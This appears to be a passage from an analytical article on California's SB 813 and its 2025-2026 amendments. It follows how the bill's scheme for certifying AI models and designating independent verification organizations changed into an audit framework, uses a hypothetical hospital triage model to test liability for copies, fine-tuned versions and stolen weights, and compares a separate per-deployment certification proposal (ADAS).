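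A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy pointed out that the defence would still apply while the Attorney General was moving to end the body's designation, or after the body had begun to decertify the developer. It also objected that the Attorney General had to designate at least one body, even if no applicant was good enough.

Business groups opposed other provisions. The California Chamber of Commerce said terms such as "significant harm" and "heightened care" were unclear, and that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose the bodies. TechNet, a technology trade group, worried that the independence rules would exclude people with practical experience, and wanted California to build on existing standards organisations' work.

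McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a weaker protection. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the 1 May version created a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A court would assume this unless the injured person rebutted it with evidence. The agreed amendments also clarified that the bodies would certify particular models and applications. The March text had been confusing because it required them to certify developers' care but decertify models. The Appropriations Committee held the bill later that month, and it didn't advance again until January 2026.

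### Copies and fine-tuned versions

The March text defined a model as a system that infers outputs from its inputs. It did not mention weights, versions or hashes, so certifying bodies and courts would have had to decide whether a copy or a changed version was still the certified model.

If a second hospital had bought an exact copy of the triage model, the defence would probably have covered that hospital too, because the bill didn't limit the defence to particular defendants. A certifying body could have limited a certificate to named operators, or to hospitals where a nurse confirms each rating, but the bill didn't require it to.

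The clinic with stolen weights might have been able to use the defence too. A patient suing over a wrong rating would normally claim that the clinic was careless, and the exception for intentional misconduct wouldn't obviously apply, because the theft didn't cause the wrong rating. A court might well have refused to let the clinic benefit from the certificate, but the bill didn't require it to.

Whether a version fine-tuned by the hospital kept its certificate would have depended largely on the certifying body's rule for updates. But an "update" usually means a change by the developer, so a court could have treated the hospital's version either as an updated model that kept its certificate or as a new model that had none. If the certifying bodies competed for customers, as the Judiciary Committee expected, developers would have had an incentive to choose the body that allowed the most changes.

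The May version fixed the problem of copies by limiting the protection to developers, but it did not fix the problem of fine-tuning. The table shows how each version would probably have treated different defendants.

| Whom the patient sues | Defence, March 2025 | Presumption, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A second hospital with an exact copy | Protected, unless the certificate's scope excludes it | Not protected |
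| The hospital that fine-tuned the model | Protected only if the certificate still applies | Protected only if the certificate still applies and the hospital counts as a developer |
| The clinic with stolen weights | Possibly protected | Not protected |
| The original developer | Protected if the certificate applies to the version that caused the injury | Presumed careful on the same condition |

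### The January 2026 version

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version of the bill that still included certificates for models. A new state commission would designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which could be companies, nonprofits, groups of universities or partnerships. Each IVO, rather than the state, would certify models and applications that met the IVO's own requirements and decertify those that didn't. The analysis doesn't describe any power for the commission to revoke an IVO's designation. It describes a public register of IVOs and their standards, but not one of certified models.

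The summary of this version on BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) page includes no legal protection for certified models. The presumption appears in the floor analysis's section on costs, but that section also uses the certifying bodies' 2025 name, so it was probably out of date.

Fathom argued that IVOs could adapt their standards as technology and risks changed, unlike fixed regulations. It compared IVOs to the bodies behind accounting standards and LEED, a certification scheme for environmentally friendly buildings. The comparison helps explain how a private body can set standards, but a certified AI model, unlike a building, can be quickly copied or retrained on new data.

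TechNet objected that the scheme lacked "clear incentives and sufficient guardrails". It was at least partly right about incentives, because without legal protection a developer would have gained little from a certificate except its customers' trust. The Judiciary Committee, however, had suggested in 2025 that trust might be enough.

The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7. By June 2026 the bill no longer included the model certificate, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The commission would instead write standards for auditors to use, with one tier for compliance with state law and a higher tier for systems that went well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could know enough about every industry that uses AI. TechNet warned that other states, including Ohio and Connecticut,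 were developing their own schemes and that companies could face conflicting standards. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the two tiers.

### The law signed in September 2026

The final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs, but sets no date for the first designation. An IVO is now an auditor that the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. It may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

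The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation. These must account for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence. The list no longer includes harm caused by a system the auditor had approved. This change is fairer to careful auditors, because even a good audit can miss a fault, but it may make the agency slower to act against poor auditors.

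The law does not certify models or require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The audits it defines examine a company's internal controls and processes for complying with state law. An audit could therefore find the triage developer's controls sound without establishing how often its model missed a heart attack.

In a lawsuit over harm from developing, modifying or using an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a patient sued the hospital over its fine-tuned version, the court could consider an audit of the original but give it less weight because the model had changed. A court could also decide that the audit showed almost nothing about how carefully the clinic used its stolen copy. This is more sensible than an all-or-nothing defence, though companies will find it harder to predict the outcome.

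The clause doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO. If the agency ended an IVO's designation, the IVO's earlier audits would apparently still be relevant, although a court could also consider why the designation ended. The law creates no model certificate to revoke, so it lets the state act only against the auditor.

Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter written the day after the August amendments, opposed the designation scheme as premature. The trade group objected that the bill didn't require IVOs to have minimum experience or recognised accreditation. It also criticised the clause on lawsuits because the bill didn't specify who would decide that a standard was "identified". That criticism still applies to the final law, which requires working groups to help identify standards but sets no procedure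 for adopting them.

The alliance also feared that companies would feel forced to get audits in case someone sued them. It wanted the bill to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The law partly addresses this concern by creating no liability solely for failing to follow a standard. But it doesn't prevent a patient's lawyer from pointing out that the developer could have had an audit and chose not to.

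OpenAI is a member of the alliance but was more positive about the result. According to CIO Dive, the company called California's new laws a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. The governor also signed a companion bill that day, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects more audits to be required eventually.

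McNerney's office and Fathom describe the law as the first state framework of its kind (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). That claim is doubtful, because Virginia's governor approved a bill on independent verification organizations in April (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026).

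### A certificate for each deployment

In January 2026, while California was still considering certificates for models, a paper proposed certifying each use of a model separately. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, calls the scheme the AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS). It describes a deployment as

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U),

where M is the model, D its data, A the actions it can take, H the role of human supervisors, C the controls for stopping it, and U its intended use. An assessor would give the deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. The certificate requires every score to reach a threshold set for that use and jurisdiction. Risk here means the likelihood and severity of harm, so the scale presumably gives safer systems higher scores.

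Suppose the threshold for triage is 70 on every score. The clinic's deployment gets 85, 80, 78, 40 and 90. The 40 is for human control, because no nurse checks the ratings. The clinic fails because of that score, even though its average is 74.6. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also exceed the threshold. A hospital that scored 74 for human control, with a margin of 6 points either way, would fail too, because its true score could be as low as 68.

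Each certificate would have an expiry date. The issuer could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, if the evidence proved inaccurate, if regulators raised the thresholds, or if the system changed beyond its approved scope. The issuer would record each revocation in a public log.

ADAS is clearer about copying and fine-tuning than SB 813 was in 2025. An exact copy at a second hospital is a new deployment and needs its own certificate. Fine-tuning changes M, so the hospital would need a new assessment unless the approved scope allowed for the change. The clinic couldn't use the honest hospital's certificate, and revoking the clinic's certificate, if it had one, wouldn't affect the hospital. The drawback is that a developer with 500 hospital customers might need 500 assessments, although many could share the same evidence about the model.

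Saparning relies on insurers to enforce the scheme by refusing to cover uncertified systems. That could work for hospitals that need insurance, but the paper's claim that a system that no longer complies "automatically becomes legally and economically non-operational" goes too far, because a clinic could keep using the model and hide this from its insurer. The paper also suggests that hashes would expose fake audits, but they wouldn't expose a report that was false from the start.

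ADAS remains a proposal by one author. The paper doesn't explain in enough detail how to turn test results into scores, so two assessors could score the same triage system quite differently. Under its timeline, insurers would adopt the scheme in 2026 and 2027 and regulators would follow, but no government or insurer appears to have adopted it.
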